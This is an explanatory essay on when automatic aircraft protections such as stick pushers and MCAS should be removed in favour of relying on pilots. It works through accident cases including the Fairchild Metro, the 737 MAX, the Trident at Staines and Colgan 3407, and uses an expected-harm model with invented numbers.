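# When to remove automatic protective functions and rely on the operator

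## Automatic protection and the two ways it can fail

A protective function is an action a system takes automatically to keep itself out of a dangerous state. Some aircraft lower their nose when the wing is about to lose lift. Nuclear plants have interlocks that close valves on a pressure signal. AI systems in public use are trained to refuse some requests and have classifiers that block dangerous content. Designers add these functions because the operator, the person in charge at the moment of danger, sometimes fails to act, but the functions sometimes act when nothing is wrong.

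When false actions become frequent or harmful, someone usually proposes removing the function and relying on a trained operator. In aviation, the debate has centred on the stick pusher of the Fairchild Metro, a small commuter airliner, and on MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software that moves the tailplane to push the nose down. US nuclear regulators allowed reactor operators to remove an interlock. Aircraft stalls are the easiest case for understanding the dispute.

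### Stalls, vanes and three kinds of protection

A wing makes lift by meeting the oncoming air at a slight upward angle, called the angle of attack. Lift grows with this angle until it reaches a critical value. Beyond that, the smooth flow over the top of the wing breaks away, lift drops sharply and the aircraft sinks. This is called a stall, which the FAA's *Stall and Stick Pusher Training* (2012), a circular the US aviation regulator has since replaced, defines as a loss of lift "caused by exceeding the airplane's critical angle of attack". To recover, the pilot lowers the nose, and the aircraft loses height. At high altitude the loss is likely to be several thousand feet, according to the FAA's replacement circular, *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017).

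Airspeed is only a rough guide to how close an aircraft is to stalling. *Stall warnings in high capacity aircraft* (2013), a study by the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, explains that in a turn banked at 60 degrees the wing has to carry twice the aircraft's weight, which raises the stalling speed by about 40 per cent. The study also describes a Boeing 717 whose stall warning went off twice as it turned towards the runway at Alice Springs in September 2008. The aircraft was only slightly below its normal approach speed, but it was banked at 28 degrees and its nose rose four degrees in one second.

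Aircraft therefore measure the angle itself, usually with a vane, a small pivoting fin that sticks out from the fuselage or a wing tip. The airflow swings the vane into line, and an electrical sensor at the pivot turns its position into a signal. A computer works out the wing's angle of attack from that signal, corrects for such things as the position of the flaps, and compares the result with a preset limit. The measurement can be wrong because the vane samples the air at only one spot, and flying slightly sideways disturbs the air there. The FAA's flight test guide (2018) lists this effect among its safety concerns for test crews. A mechanic who sets the vane a few degrees out also shifts every later reading. Even a perfect vane does not measure the condition of the wing, which may stall at a smaller angle than usual if it carries ice.

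Aircraft use the measurement in different ways. A stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column, only warns the pilot. According to the ATSB, stall warnings on most aircraft come on when the speed has fallen to about 20 per cent above the stalling speed.

A stick pusher automatically pushes the control column forward to lower the nose, typically when the stall margin has shrunk to less than 10 per cent. The aviation reference article *Stick Pusher* explains that some designs need one because their aerodynamics alone cannot meet the certification rules, and others because they are prone to a deep stall, from which recovery may be impossible. Under the FAA test guide, the pusher's activation on these aircraft can count as the point at which the aircraft has stalled, even though the wing may still be producing lift.

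Envelope protection works earlier, on the pilot's commands. In aircraft with electronic flight controls, software can block or resist any command that would take the angle of attack past a limit, so a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets only the maximum safe angle. The FAA reports that aircraft with this protection have generally had fewer stall accidents and incidents, and that those that do occur typically follow a failure of the protection, which leaves the pilot flying in a degraded mode. An Airbus A380 lost part of its protection in November 2010, after an engine burst on departure from Singapore and damaged other systems. The conventional stall warning came back into operation, and the stick shaker went off just before touchdown.

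A false reading from a vane produces distracting noise and vibration if the aircraft has a shaker, but with a pusher or envelope protection it can move the aircraft or stop the pilot from moving it.

### Missed demands and false actions

A *demand* is an occasion when the danger is real and the function is needed, such as when a crew lets the speed decay on approach without noticing and the wing nears its critical angle. A *failure on demand* occurs when the function does not act on such an occasion, or does not act well enough. AOPA's *NTSB issues 'urgent' advice for Hawker jet stall tests* reports that a Hawker 900XP business jet crashed in Utah in 2024 during a stall test when its stall protection did not activate. Such a failure can happen without any part breaking. Investigators of the Hawker events also found that ice, or bent vortex generators (small fins that keep the airflow attached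 to the wing), had caused stalls before the stick pusher activated.

The opposite failure is a *spurious actuation*, in which the protection acts when there is no danger. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation A-84-66* (1984), a letter from the US accident investigator, describes a stick pusher with a badly adjusted vane that pushed an aircraft's nose down when it was 5 to 10 feet above a runway in Chicago. TBX's *AD 2026-12-01*, a company's commentary on an airworthiness directive, gives a current example, a stick shaker and pusher on the Pilatus PC-12/47E that could trigger wrongly during approach.

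*Operator response* means noticing the danger, working out what it is and taking the right action, without the protective function. The crew at Alice Springs did most of this. After the shaker went off, they lowered the nose and added power, but they did not reduce the bank, although Boeing's manual required it. *Authority* is how far the function can move the controls and whether the operator can overcome it. In the aircraft of the NTSB letter, a pilot had to pull with 60 pounds of force to counteract the pusher. An *override* is a means of overpowering, silencing or switching off the function. In a second incident in that letter, the copilot deactivated a defective pusher after it had fired several times.

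The two kinds of failure are connected through the angle of attack at which the pusher fires. If the designer lowers that angle, the pusher will catch more real stalls, including those on an iced wing, but it will also fire in gusts and tight turns from which the pilot was already recovering. The Australian figures give some idea of how often. Airlines and crews reported 245 stall warnings and warning-system problems to the ATSB between 2008 and 2012. Of these, 163 were genuine stick shaker activations, almost all momentary. None ended in a stall, and no stick pusher fired. If all of those aircraft had carried pushers set to the shaker's angle, the pushers might have forced the nose down more than a hundred times in five years when the crews didn't need them.

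Adding equipment has the same problem. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of lecture slides on industrial safety systems by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of two shut-off valves in line on one pipe. Closing either valve stops the flow, so the protection fails on demand only if both jam open. But adding the second valve also means that either of two valves can close by mistake. In general, a function that acts when at least k of its n channels (sensors, computers or valves) call for action can lose n − k channels and still act on a real demand. It can also receive up to k − 1 false signals without acting when there is no demand. With two channels, the function can tolerate one lost channel but no false signals if either channel is enough to trigger it, and one false signal but no lost channels if both must agree.

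Adding a third channel and requiring any two to agree lets the function tolerate one dead channel and one false signal. As an invented example, suppose each channel gives 0.05 false signals a year. If any one of the three can trigger the function, it would misfire 0.15 times a year. If two must agree, the rate falls to about 0.005 by Lundteigen and Rausand's formula, assuming that repairs take a day and that one false signal in ten has a cause common to all the channels. Nearly all of the remaining 0.005 comes from those common causes, such as a faulty calibration procedure that a workshop applies to every vane, so adding more channels of the same kind would not remove it.

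Designers also have to choose which failure they prefer, and industries choose differently. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, a spurious actuation counts as a "safe failure" because the plant still ends up shut down. Lundteigen and Rausand give counterexamples: an airbag that inflates while the car is moving, or a valve that wrongly closes the outlet of a production separator. They add that false actions reduce confidence in the system and that restarting after a needless shutdown has its own hazards. An aircraft in flight has no safe shut-down state, so pusher designers prefer a missed push to a mistaken one. According to the reference article *Stall Protection Systems (SPS)*, which states this preference, such systems normally have at least two computers with independent sensors, and both must agree before the pusher moves. The failure of one computer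 is therefore enough to disable the protection.

### When removal lowers the expected harm

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a way to choose between a person and a machine for detecting failures. It takes the chance that each will miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, and weighs these by the costs and by how often real failures occur. The same approach works for removing a protective function, with seven quantities:

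- s is the number of spurious actuations per aircraft per year, and r is the chance that the operator fails to recover from one.
- d is the number of demands per aircraft per year.
- qh is the chance that the operator, alone, fails to deal with a demand.
- qa is the chance that the function and the operator behind it both fail.
- Hs is the harm from a spurious actuation that ends badly, and Hd the harm from a demand that ends badly.

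While the aircraft carries the function, the expected harm per year is s·r·Hs + d·qa·Hd. Once engineers have taken it out, no spurious actuations remain and the expected harm is d·qh·Hd. Removal lowers expected harm when

s·r·Hs > d·(qh − qa)·Hd

The left side is the harm that the function causes, and the right side is the harm that it prevents.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a bad outcome means losing the aircraft in either case, so Hs = Hd and the two cancel. Each aircraft has one demand every hundred years (d = 0.01). The pilot alone fails one demand in ten (qh = 0.1), while the pilot and function together fail one in two hundred (qa = 0.005). The pilot fails to recover from one spurious actuation in a hundred (r = 0.01). The right side is then 0.01 × (0.1 − 0.005) = 0.00095. If the function misfires once in twenty years (s = 0.05), the left side is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005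 and the function should stay. If it misfires once in five years (s = 0.2), the left side is 0.002 and it should be removed. The two sides are equal at s = 0.095, a little under one false action per aircraft per decade.

Modest changes in the other terms can reverse the answer. If better training halves qh to 0.05, the right side drops to 0.00045, and the function that misfires only once in twenty years should also be removed. If training stays the same but the false actions happen closer to the ground, so that r doubles to 0.02, the left side for that function is 0.001 and removal is narrowly better.

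The terms also affect one another. Lowering the pusher's trigger angle raises s and reduces qa. Frequent false actions may teach pilots to fight the pusher, which raises qa because a pilot who overpowers a correct push defeats the protection. Pilots fight the pusher even without bad experience of it. The FAA reports that most instructors say pilots usually pull back against the pusher the first time they encounter it, regardless of what they learned in the classroom.

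Of the seven quantities, s is the easiest to estimate, because a push on a healthy aircraft tends to get reported. Engineers can still neglect it. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, describes process-industry safety engineers as preoccupied with failure on demand and often unfamiliar with the spurious trip rate, although their standard requires them to specify one. The harms are fairly clear in aviation, where the worst case for either kind of failure is the loss of the aircraft. In a plant where a false action only halts production, Hs may be far smaller than Hd.

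The other values are usually guesses. Real demands are so rare that d is hard to estimate. Every pusher-related report in the five years of Australian data concerned a system fault that produced no push, and a count of zero shows only that the rate is low. The value of r depends on height, weather and authority, so a figure from cruising flight can't be used for a landing. The value of qh is probably the least known, because nobody observes how the operator would have done alone while the function is there to step in. Simulators can help somewhat, but the FAA concedes that surprise is difficult to create in training, and surprise is a large part of what makes a real stall dangerous.

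Because so many terms are uncertain, people can reach three different conclusions about the same aircraft. Some would remove the function because they think its false actions do more harm than it prevents and a trained operator can do its job. Others would keep and repair it because they attribute a high s to faults in sensors, logic or maintenance that engineers can correct. A third group would keep it but let the operator overrule it, which reduces r but creates some risk that the operator will overrule a correct action.

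## The case for removing the automatic function

Safety officials made two well-known proposals to remove a stall-related function from an existing airliner. In *Safety Recommendation A-88-153 through -155* (1988), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked the FAA for tests of whether the Metro III, a later model of the Fairchild commuter airliner, needed its stick pusher, and for the pusher to be permanently disconnected if the tests showed it did not. In November 2019 Jim Marko, an engineering manager at the regulator Transport Canada, urged his counterparts abroad to have MCAS removed from the Boeing 737 MAX. Both proposals concerned whether one function on one aircraft added more danger than it removed, and neither opposed automatic protection in general.

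### False pushes on the Fairchild Metro

The original Metro failed part of its certification tests. When test pilots stalled it under power with the load towards the tail, it rolled more than 15 degrees during the recovery, further than the rules allowed. All Metros therefore carried a stall avoidance system with an audible warning and a stick pusher. The Metro III had the system too, although it was a rather different aircraft. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988), it had a 57-foot wingspan, compared with a little over 46 feet for the Metro II, and more powerful engines.

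In its letter of July 1984, the NTSB discussed two false pushes. Mechanics traced the one just above the Chicago runway, in June 1981, to a recently replaced vane that had probably not been calibrated. A defective servo in the pusher's clutch caused the other, in September 1982, during an instrument approach to Muskegon, Michigan, in very poor weather. Crews normally tested the system before the first flight of the day, but in both cases this test apparently did not reveal the fault. The FAA's files contained 14 more unwarranted nose-down commands on Metros during take-off or landing in the five years before March 1984. A pilot near the ground has little time to find the switch and must overpower the pusher.

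The NTSB was also investigating a January 1984 crash at Terre Haute, Indiana, in which a Metro dived steeply into the ground shortly after take-off, killing three people. Investigators worried that the pusher might be responsible, but did not conclude that it had caused the crash.

At this stage the NTSB wanted the system repaired. In recommendation A-84-66, it asked the FAA to review the system's design, installation and maintenance and to prevent further false pushes. The FAA responded in November 1985 with a directive that required airlines to inspect and calibrate the system's computer every 600 hours for one make and every 2,000 hours for a second, more reliable make. The directive also required a shield on a wire between the second make of computer and the pusher's clutch. The NTSB accepted this and closed the recommendation. It later judged that false pushes had become less frequent.

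Stick pusher malfunctions did not stop altogether. In September 1986 the pusher on a Metro III activated during an approach to Cincinnati. The crew could not disengage it, and both pilots had to pull hard on the control column. Water had collected under the cockpit floor and entered an electrical connector, where it first triggered the pusher and then kept the clutch from releasing. Fairchild told the NTSB that failures in the pusher's clutches and motor could raise its force to between 119 and 146 pounds, compared with the 60 pounds given in the 1984 letter.

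### AVAir flight 3378

On the night of 19 February 1988, AVAir flight 3378, a Metro III with two pilots and ten passengers, took off from Raleigh-Durham airport in North Carolina in fog and drizzle. The controller asked the crew to turn right as soon as feasible because a jet was about to depart behind them. They began the turn at about 200 feet. The bank reached 40 to 45 degrees, roughly twice what a normal instrument turn needs. The aircraft crashed at the edge of a reservoir less than a minute after lift-off, killing everyone on board.

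A banked wing directs part of its lift sideways, so the pilot has to pull back on the column to hold altitude. The NTSB calculated that a Metro III trimmed for the climb needs about 10 pounds of pull in a normal turn and about 40 in a 45-degree bank. A pilot who pulled with only 10 pounds in the steeper turn would have hit the ground about where flight 3378 did. The aircraft had no voice or flight data recorder, so the reconstruction is based on four radar returns and the wreckage.

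In the wreckage, investigators found the switch for the stall avoidance system in the disengaged position. The filament in one of the system's fault lights was stretched, so the bulb was probably lit on impact. The investigators concluded that the crew believed the system had developed a fault and switched it off during the take-off or climb.

The pusher had probably not fired. When the system's computer detects a fault, a steady fault light comes on and the computer cuts power to the pusher's clutch. A flashing light means the crew have disengaged the clutch or a fault has disabled the motor. In both cases, the pusher can move the column only if a second, unrelated fault occurs at the same time. The drum through which the pusher pulls on the controls also lacked the marks that appear when pilots resist the pusher. Two of the NTSB's five members, John Lauber and Joseph Nall, were less sure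 and wanted the probable cause to mention an "actual or perceived fault". Lauber wrote that the evidence could not establish whether the pusher had fired.

The majority blamed the crew's response to the fault they perceived, together with the first officer's poor instrument scan and the captain's inadequate monitoring. It also criticised the airline for not acting on reports of the first officer's difficulties, and the FAA for its supervision of the airline, so the pusher was one of many factors.

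On the majority's account, the stick pusher contributed to the accident by distracting the crew of flight 3378, who were dealing with it while their aircraft descended, even though it could no longer push. To switch the system off, a pilot had to notice the warning, work out what it referred to, remember the response, find the switch and move it. The crew also had to pull a circuit breaker to the left of the captain's seat. AVAir taught its pilots to do this for any fault in the system, and the flight manuals did not state that they could delay responding to a fault light. Pilots at the airline had some reason to fear the pusher, since its director of operations and its former training manager had each had a pusher activate on final approach.

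This led the NTSB to an argument for removal that did not depend on the pusher misfiring. In a letter of December 1988, the board reasoned that a system fault at a critical moment might do more harm than the pusher did good in the early stages of a stall. It also called the need for a pusher on the Metro III "questionable" because the aircraft was inherently more stable than the Metro II. In Recommendation A-88-154, the board asked the FAA for a special airworthiness review of the Metro III. It recommended that airlines permanently disengage the pusher on every Metro III if the tests failed to show a need for it.

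The comparison of expected harms needs another term to capture this argument, because s counts only false pushes. Let f be the number of fault warnings per aircraft per year, and p the chance that the crew's response to one ends in a crash. If every bad outcome means losing the aircraft, removal lowers expected harm when

s·r + f·p > d·(qh − qa)

The invented pusher from the earlier example misfires once in twenty years. False pushes destroy 0.0005 aircraft a year and the pusher saves 0.00095, so it should stay. If each aircraft also has one fault warning every ten years (f = 0.1) and one response in two hundred ends in a crash (p = 0.005), the warnings add another 0.0005. The left side then rises to 0.001, and removal becomes narrowly better. A monitor that shuts the pusher down whenever it detects a fault reduces s, but it also produces the warnings included in f.

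Revising the flight manual can be a simpler remedy than removing the pusher. In recommendation A-88-153, the NTSB asked the FAA to revise the manual so that crews would treat the fault light as a caution and deal with it after more urgent tasks. If the revision halved p in the invented example, the left side would fall to 0.00075 and the pusher should stay. A better manual might therefore have prevented much of the harm that the investigators attributed to the system on flight 3378, though it would not have reduced false pushes.

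There is no readily available record of how the FAA replied to A-88-154, or of whether anyone flew the tests. CASA's *Stall Avoidance System Maintenance* (1991), an order from the Australian regulator, required operators of the Metro family to inspect or modify their stall avoidance systems under a revised version of the FAA's 1985 directive. A general removal by then is unlikely, since regulators were still requiring work on the system two years after the recommendation. The order does not show whether the FAA had tested the Metro III and found that it needed a pusher, or had not acted.

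### MCAS and the two crashes

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737, the NG. Boeing had to mount them farther forward and higher on the wing because the 737 sits close to the ground (Global News, *Transport Canada official called for removal of 737 MAX software in email to other regulators*). This changed how the aircraft handled near a stall. The difficulty arose in a wind-up turn, a banked spiral that approaches a stall. US rules require the force on the control column to change smoothly during this turn, and Boeing said it had added MCAS to meet this requirement and to make the MAX handle like the NG (Gates, 2019, *Canadian air safety official urges removal of key software from Boeing 737 MAX*).

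Boeing also had a commercial reason to want the two models to feel alike. AVweb's *Canadian Official Suggests MCAS Be Scrapped On MAX* points out that Boeing sold the MAX on the promise that NG pilots would need minimal extra training, and that MCAS was a key part of this. Gates, Miletich and colleagues report in The Seattle Times that Boeing meant MCAS to work in the background, without pilot input, and only in the extreme case of a high-speed stall.

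MCAS moved the whole tailplane, while pulling the column back moves only the elevators, the smaller surfaces hinged to the rear of the tailplane. If the tailplane tilts far enough in the nose-down direction, the elevators can't counteract it even with the column fully back. A single MCAS movement might leave the pilot enough control, but MCAS could act again, and its movements could add up if the pilot didn't fully correct each one.

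The original version of MCAS took its angle of attack from one vane, so one false signal was enough to trigger it. The *Final Committee Report* of the US House Transportation Committee's investigation covers this weakness, the system's repeated activation, Boeing's rejection of an MCAS indicator light, and the removal of references that would have told pilots about the system. *The Roots of Boeing's 737 Max Crisis* (Kitroeff, Gelles and Nicas, 2019) reports that after the first crash, FAA engineers searched their files and found little about MCAS, and that the agency had never independently assessed the system's risks.

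In October 2018, false angle-of-attack data triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 as it climbed at high power after taking off from Jakarta, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Eventually the crew could not overcome the nose-down trim by pulling on the column, according to The Air Current, an aviation news site. The aircraft crashed off the Indonesian coast, killing 189 people. Boeing announced it would make MCAS less powerful and less dependent on one sensor, but it had not finished the changes when the second aircraft crashed.

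That aircraft was Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. False data again triggered MCAS during the climb. Once MCAS is off, pilots have to turn a wheel by hand to bring the tailplane back, and a critic of the aircraft told the House of Commons of Canada that this was difficult on flight 302 because the aircraft was diving so fast. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. Nicholas Robinson, Transport Canada's director general for civil aviation, later said that satellite data showed clear similarities between the two flights (Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities, *Evidence*, 2020). Canada closed its airspace to the MAX on 13 March, and the aircraft was soon grounded worldwide.

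The Metro and the MAX differ most in r, the chance that the crew fails to recover from a false action. The NTSB described all 16 false pushes in its 1984 letter as incidents, and at Chicago the pilot overpowered the pusher and landed safely. MCAS could exceed a pilot's strength on the column, and the MAX crews had to recognise a fault in software that Boeing had not told them about. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that crews would respond promptly and correctly, without allowing for the effect of many simultaneous alerts, according to a summary of the *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents*.

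### Marko's email

In November 2019, Boeing was hoping the FAA would clear a revised MCAS before the end of the year. On November 19, Marko, a 30-year veteran of Transport Canada who managed aircraft integration and safety assessment, emailed officials at the FAA and the European and Brazilian regulators. The Air Current published the email and its attached slides.

Marko was troubled that old issues remained open while new ones kept appearing. He feared that the final decision to accept the repair would "not be technically based". He wrote that MCAS had introduced "nasty behaviors that have to be suppressed", which the older 737 NG did not have. He asked whether the regulators were all clever enough to believe they had caught everything that could still go wrong. He concluded that "MCAS has to go", but only as things stood "at this point".

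Marko's example was the limit that Boeing's revised design placed on how far MCAS could move the tailplane. Boeing added the limit in response to what had happened on the Lion Air flight, so that a pilot could always overcome MCAS with the column. Marko called the limit "ineffective" and listed it as a high-risk issue that reviewers had only just discovered, more than a year after the first crash.

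Marko's slides included a diagram of the MAX's flight controls and a redesign without MCAS. He accepted that the redesigned aircraft would handle differently from the older 737 in some conditions and that this would affect its compliance with the rules, but he thought regulators "could easily find a way to accept" the difference. He wanted to make the MAX safer than the previous model, not turn it back into that model. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight control engineer, told The Air Current that Marko was in effect asking whether the aircraft could be good enough without the added uncertainty and complexity.

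Linh Le, a system safety engineer at the FAA, forwarded the email to colleagues. He wrote that, in Marko's view, MCAS had created catastrophic hazards that did not exist before, the software and its repair added too much complexity, and each of many revisions had been a "band-aid". Le added that he had held a similar perspective, "questioning the need for MCAS, at least from the system safety standpoint". His remark supports Marko's doubts about the need for MCAS but does not go as far as endorsing his redesign. paNOW's *Transport Canada official says software blamed for Boeing Max 8 crashes must go* (2019) and The New York Times, which broke the story, report both parts of Le's message, though some accounts leave unclear whether he agreed with the email or only forwarded it.

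Transport Canada confirmed that the email was genuine but did not adopt its conclusion. According to Lampert and Shepardson of Reuters, Robinson said that it reflected "working-level discussions" among certification experts and that the department had not systematically reviewed Marko's views. The FAA called the email an example of robust discussion between regulators. Brazil's regulator told The New York Times that it would consider the proposal alongside its other studies. Robinson did not include removing MCAS when he named three wider concerns to the Canadian parliament in February 2020: pilot workload, the design of the flight control system and the minimum training for crews.

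The most serious objection came from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel's study of how the FAA had certified the MAX, which the regulators had published a month before the email. It found that the aircraft without MCAS "would have been at risk of not meeting" the handling requirements because of its aerodynamics. Gates called Marko's proposal startling for this reason. An industry source told Global News that removing MCAS would present only a "minor" risk, but that the industry's strict rules would not tolerate it. A regulatory official also thought the aircraft was unlikely to comply without MCAS. Both spoke anonymously, and neither gave test results.

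### The premises behind removal

Removing a function makes sense if it adds faults, the need for it is unproven, and operators can manage the aircraft without it. There is strong evidence of added faults in both aircraft. The dispute is about whether engineers can fix those faults and keep the function.

Experience with the Metro supports both sides. The 1985 directive seems to have reduced false pushes, so repair helped. But scheduled calibration of the computer does nothing about water under the cockpit floor, the kind of unforeseen fault Marko had in mind. The NTSB regarded the Cincinnati event as highly unusual and gave it little weight. Someone who shares Marko's outlook would reply that unforeseen faults usually look unusual when they first appear, and that a list of known faults is little help in predicting the next one.

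Nobody can be sure of having caught every fault in any complex system, so if his argument rests only on the impossibility of being certain, it also counts against his own redesign, which would have changed the flight controls of a certified aircraft. The better evidence is that reviewers were still finding serious problems with this repair after a year of intense work. When a search keeps turning up defects, there are probably more to find. Removal also eliminates the function's false actions, while a repair leaves some rate of false actions that someone has to estimate.

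The reasons for doubting that the function is needed differ between the two aircraft. The Metro's pusher corrected a real deficiency in the original model, but the NTSB suspected that a longer wing and other changes had since cured it. Flight tests could settle that. On the MAX, the technical review had already found that the aircraft might fail a requirement without MCAS, so Marko also had to argue that failing it would not be very dangerous. The requirement exists because, if the column becomes lighter as the angle of attack rises, a pilot can pull too far without feeling it and so come closer to a stall.

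Regulators sometimes decide that a handling test is stricter than safety requires. In 1990 Fairchild asked the FAA to stop requiring commuter aircraft to demonstrate accelerated stalls, which a pilot enters from a banked turn while the speed falls quickly. Citing its own test flights, the company argued that such aircraft were extremely unlikely to stall this way by accident. An advisory committee agreed and in 1992 sent the FAA a draft rule to drop the test. In the draft, which appears in the FAA's *Accelerated Stalls Working Group* papers, the committee concluded that the change would not reduce safety, partly because trained and specifically qualified pilots fly these aircraft. The proposal concerned a test and not the Metro's pusher, but a case like Marko's could proceed the same way, with flight data, a public proposal and a rule change for every aircraft in the class. Marko instead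 suggested that the authorities find a way to accept one aircraft, when he already distrusted the basis for their decision.

Supporters of removal can argue that flying without MCAS is easier for pilots than dealing with a faulty one. Without MCAS, the control column feels lighter than it should in a rare manoeuvre, whereas a pilot with a faulty MCAS has to diagnose a false nose-down command, often close to the ground, and carry out a procedure. Robinson told the Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities that after the Lion Air crash Canada required its MAX crews to memorise all five steps of that procedure, where previously they had memorised two and read the rest from a handbook. If regulators trust pilots to carry out this procedure, it seems odd not to trust them to fly with a lighter column.

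The comparison is persuasive about handling, but it leaves out cases where the crew haven't noticed that they are near a stall. A test pilot who deliberately stalls a Metro III at a safe height can measure how far it rolls and how much force the recovery takes, but not whether two distracted pilots in fog would recognise the stall in time. The NTSB proposed to decide the matter by testing the aircraft, and Marko expected the regulators to accept its handling, but neither offered evidence about how a surprised crew would cope without the function.

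## The case for keeping the function and repairing it

The main reason for keeping stall protection is that accident investigators have some evidence of how surprised crews behave near a stall. Supporters accept that stick pushers and similar functions misfire, but they attribute each misfire to a defect, such as a badly set vane or water in a connector, that engineers can find and correct without removing the protection. They add that pilots can't always make up for the loss of the function, and that on some aircraft no amount of skill would be enough.

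### The deep stall

Many jets designed around 1960 had engines at the rear of the fuselage and a T-tail, with the tailplane on top of the fin. When such an aircraft stalls, the turbulent wake from the wing can spread over the tailplane and make the elevators ineffective. The pilot then can't lower the nose, a condition called a deep stall. According to the American aviation magazine Flying, swept wings make the problem worse because they stall badly and give little natural warning.

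The best-known demonstration involved the BAC One-Eleven, a British short-haul jet with a T-tail. On 22 October 1963 the prototype was on its 53rd test flight, loaded as far towards the tail as the company had cleared. The crew completed four stalls with the flaps up, then lowered the flaps and began a fifth between 15,000 and 16,000 feet. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the elevators responded at first but then floated fully up, even though the pilot was pushing hard on the column. The aircraft sank in a nearly level attitude at about 180 feet per second. The crew applied full power, but this only pitched the nose up. The crash killed all seven people on board, three test pilots and four engineers.

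These were test pilots who expected a stall and had plenty of height, but none of this helped once the angle of attack had passed a certain value. In the expected-harm comparison, qh (the chance that the operator alone fails) is close to 1 beyond that angle, whatever the training, so the protection has to act before the aircraft reaches it.

A contributor to *One-Eleven crashes*, a pilots' forum thread, lists the changes that followed: fully powered elevators, a different leading edge on the wing, and a stick pusher. A forum post is weak evidence for the details, but *Flying* also lists stick pushers among the standard safeguards against deep stalls.

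This argument is very strong for aircraft that can enter a deep stall. It doesn't cover the two disputed functions, because the Metro's pusher dealt with a roll during recovery and MCAS dealt with the feel of the control column. For those functions, the case for protection depends on how typical crews behave as an ordinary stall approaches.

### The Trident at Staines

The *Report of the Public Inquiry* (1973), from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), explains why the Hawker Siddeley Trident, a British three-engined jet with a T-tail, needed artificial protection against stalling. Older aircraft shook as they neared a stall and then dropped their nose, which gave the pilot a warning that could not be false. The Trident's designers largely lost this behaviour when they made the wing more efficient, and at the stall the aircraft's nose dipped slightly and then rose.

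They therefore fitted a stick shaker and a stick pusher, both fed by two probes, one on each side of the fuselage. Either probe could start the shaker, but a pneumatic ram pushed the control columns forward only if both probes triggered it. A lever between the pilots switched the pusher off.

On 18 June 1972 a British European Airways (BEA) Trident left Heathrow for Brussels in cloud and turbulence. It was flying too slowly when, 114 seconds after the start of the take-off run, someone in the cockpit retracted the droops, hinged sections along the wing's leading edge that let the aircraft fly slowly without stalling. The minimum speed for retracting them was 225 knots, and the aircraft was doing 162. Retracting them raised the stalling speed by about 30 knots, which put the wing on the edge of a stall although the crew had not slowed down or raised the nose.

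The stick shaker started, and the stick pusher fired about half a second later. It lowered the nose, and as the angle of attack rose again it fired twice more. One second after the third push, a crew member pulled the lever that disabled the pusher. The nose went up, the Trident entered a deep stall, and 22 seconds later it hit a field near Staines. All 118 people on board died.

The inquiry found that the crew could have saved the aircraft by extending the droops again, or by holding the column forward after a push. It believed that a severe heart condition had impaired the captain's judgement. It also found that nobody had taught the crew that retracting the droops early would trigger the shaker and the pusher almost together. Their training had led them to expect the shaker first and the pusher later, if at all. The inquiry considered the crew's decision to switch off the pusher "inevitable",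 because their speed and attitude looked normal and the pusher kept forcing the aircraft towards the ground.

Earlier false warnings may have taught the crew to distrust the pusher, and there is some evidence of such distrust among BEA's pilots. Captain Childs, an experienced Trident captain, used to ask his co-pilots what they would do if the stall warning went off. More than half said they would pull the override lever as soon as they felt the shaker. He thought they had heard about incidents from the aircraft's early days and feared that a false push could fly them into the ground. But after the crash, BEA asked 21 captains who had seen co-pilots respond to real stall warnings, and all were satisfied with the response.

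The inquiry could not reconcile the two accounts. It suggested that the co-pilots might have thought Childs was testing them on malfunctions, and that the crash might have influenced the captains' answers. It gave the question little weight because the crew had let the pusher act three times before disabling it. Distrust may have made the crew more willing to override the pusher, but the evidence better supports the explanation that they did not know what the push meant.

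An incident two years earlier supports the same conclusion. In May 1970 the crew of another BEA Trident retracted the equivalent surfaces too early after leaving Heathrow for Naples, and the pusher fired twice. The captain decided the warning was false. The co-pilot was turning to pull the override lever when he noticed on a gauge that the surfaces were up, and he extended them again. BEA's engineers found no mechanical fault, and the airline closed the case without telling its pilots what had happened.

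The pusher's record was good. The AAIB report counts ten pushes on BEA's Tridents between 1965 and 1973, eight of them in flight. Of those eight, four were certainly genuine, a fifth very probably was, and three were false. Two of the false pushes happened on one aircraft in February 1966 and the third came after Staines, so before the accident BEA's crews had gone more than six years without a false push in the air. The inquiry also credits research and modifications with reducing the rate of shaker activations from 1.7 per thousand flying hours in 1966 to 0.65 in 1972. Captains had reported most of these activations as false, but not always correctly. Two pilots realised while giving evidence that warnings they had thought false were probably real.

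These counts allow a rough comparison with real numbers. If false pushes and demands occurred in the ratio of three to five, and every bad outcome meant losing the aircraft, removing the Trident's pusher would have lowered expected harm only if

3r > 5(qh − qa)

If the pusher reduced the chance of a crash on each demand by 0.1, r would have to exceed 0.17, or about one crash for every six false pushes. Eight events are too few for a precise answer, and 0.1 is a guess. But false pushes did not far outnumber genuine ones on the Trident, and its pilots would have been wrong to assume that a push was probably false.

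### Colgan Air 3407 and Air France 447

On the night of 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air Q400, a twin-engined turboprop, was approaching Buffalo, New York, in icing conditions. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) reports that the crew had set a switch that activates the stick shaker at an airspeed about 15 knots higher, to allow for possible ice on the wing. But they were using landing speeds for a wing without ice, and neither pilot noticed the airspeed falling.

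The stick shaker went off at 131 knots, about 20 knots above the stall, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain added power but also pulled the column back with 37 pounds of force, which took the wing past its critical angle and stalled the aircraft. The stick pusher then fired three times, and the captain pulled against it with 41, 90 and finally 160 pounds of force. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one person in a house.

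The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's response to the stick shaker. He pulled back on the control column and kept pulling harder, which went against his training and which the board considered consistent with "startle and confusion". On this account, he had not formed a considered opinion about the pusher.

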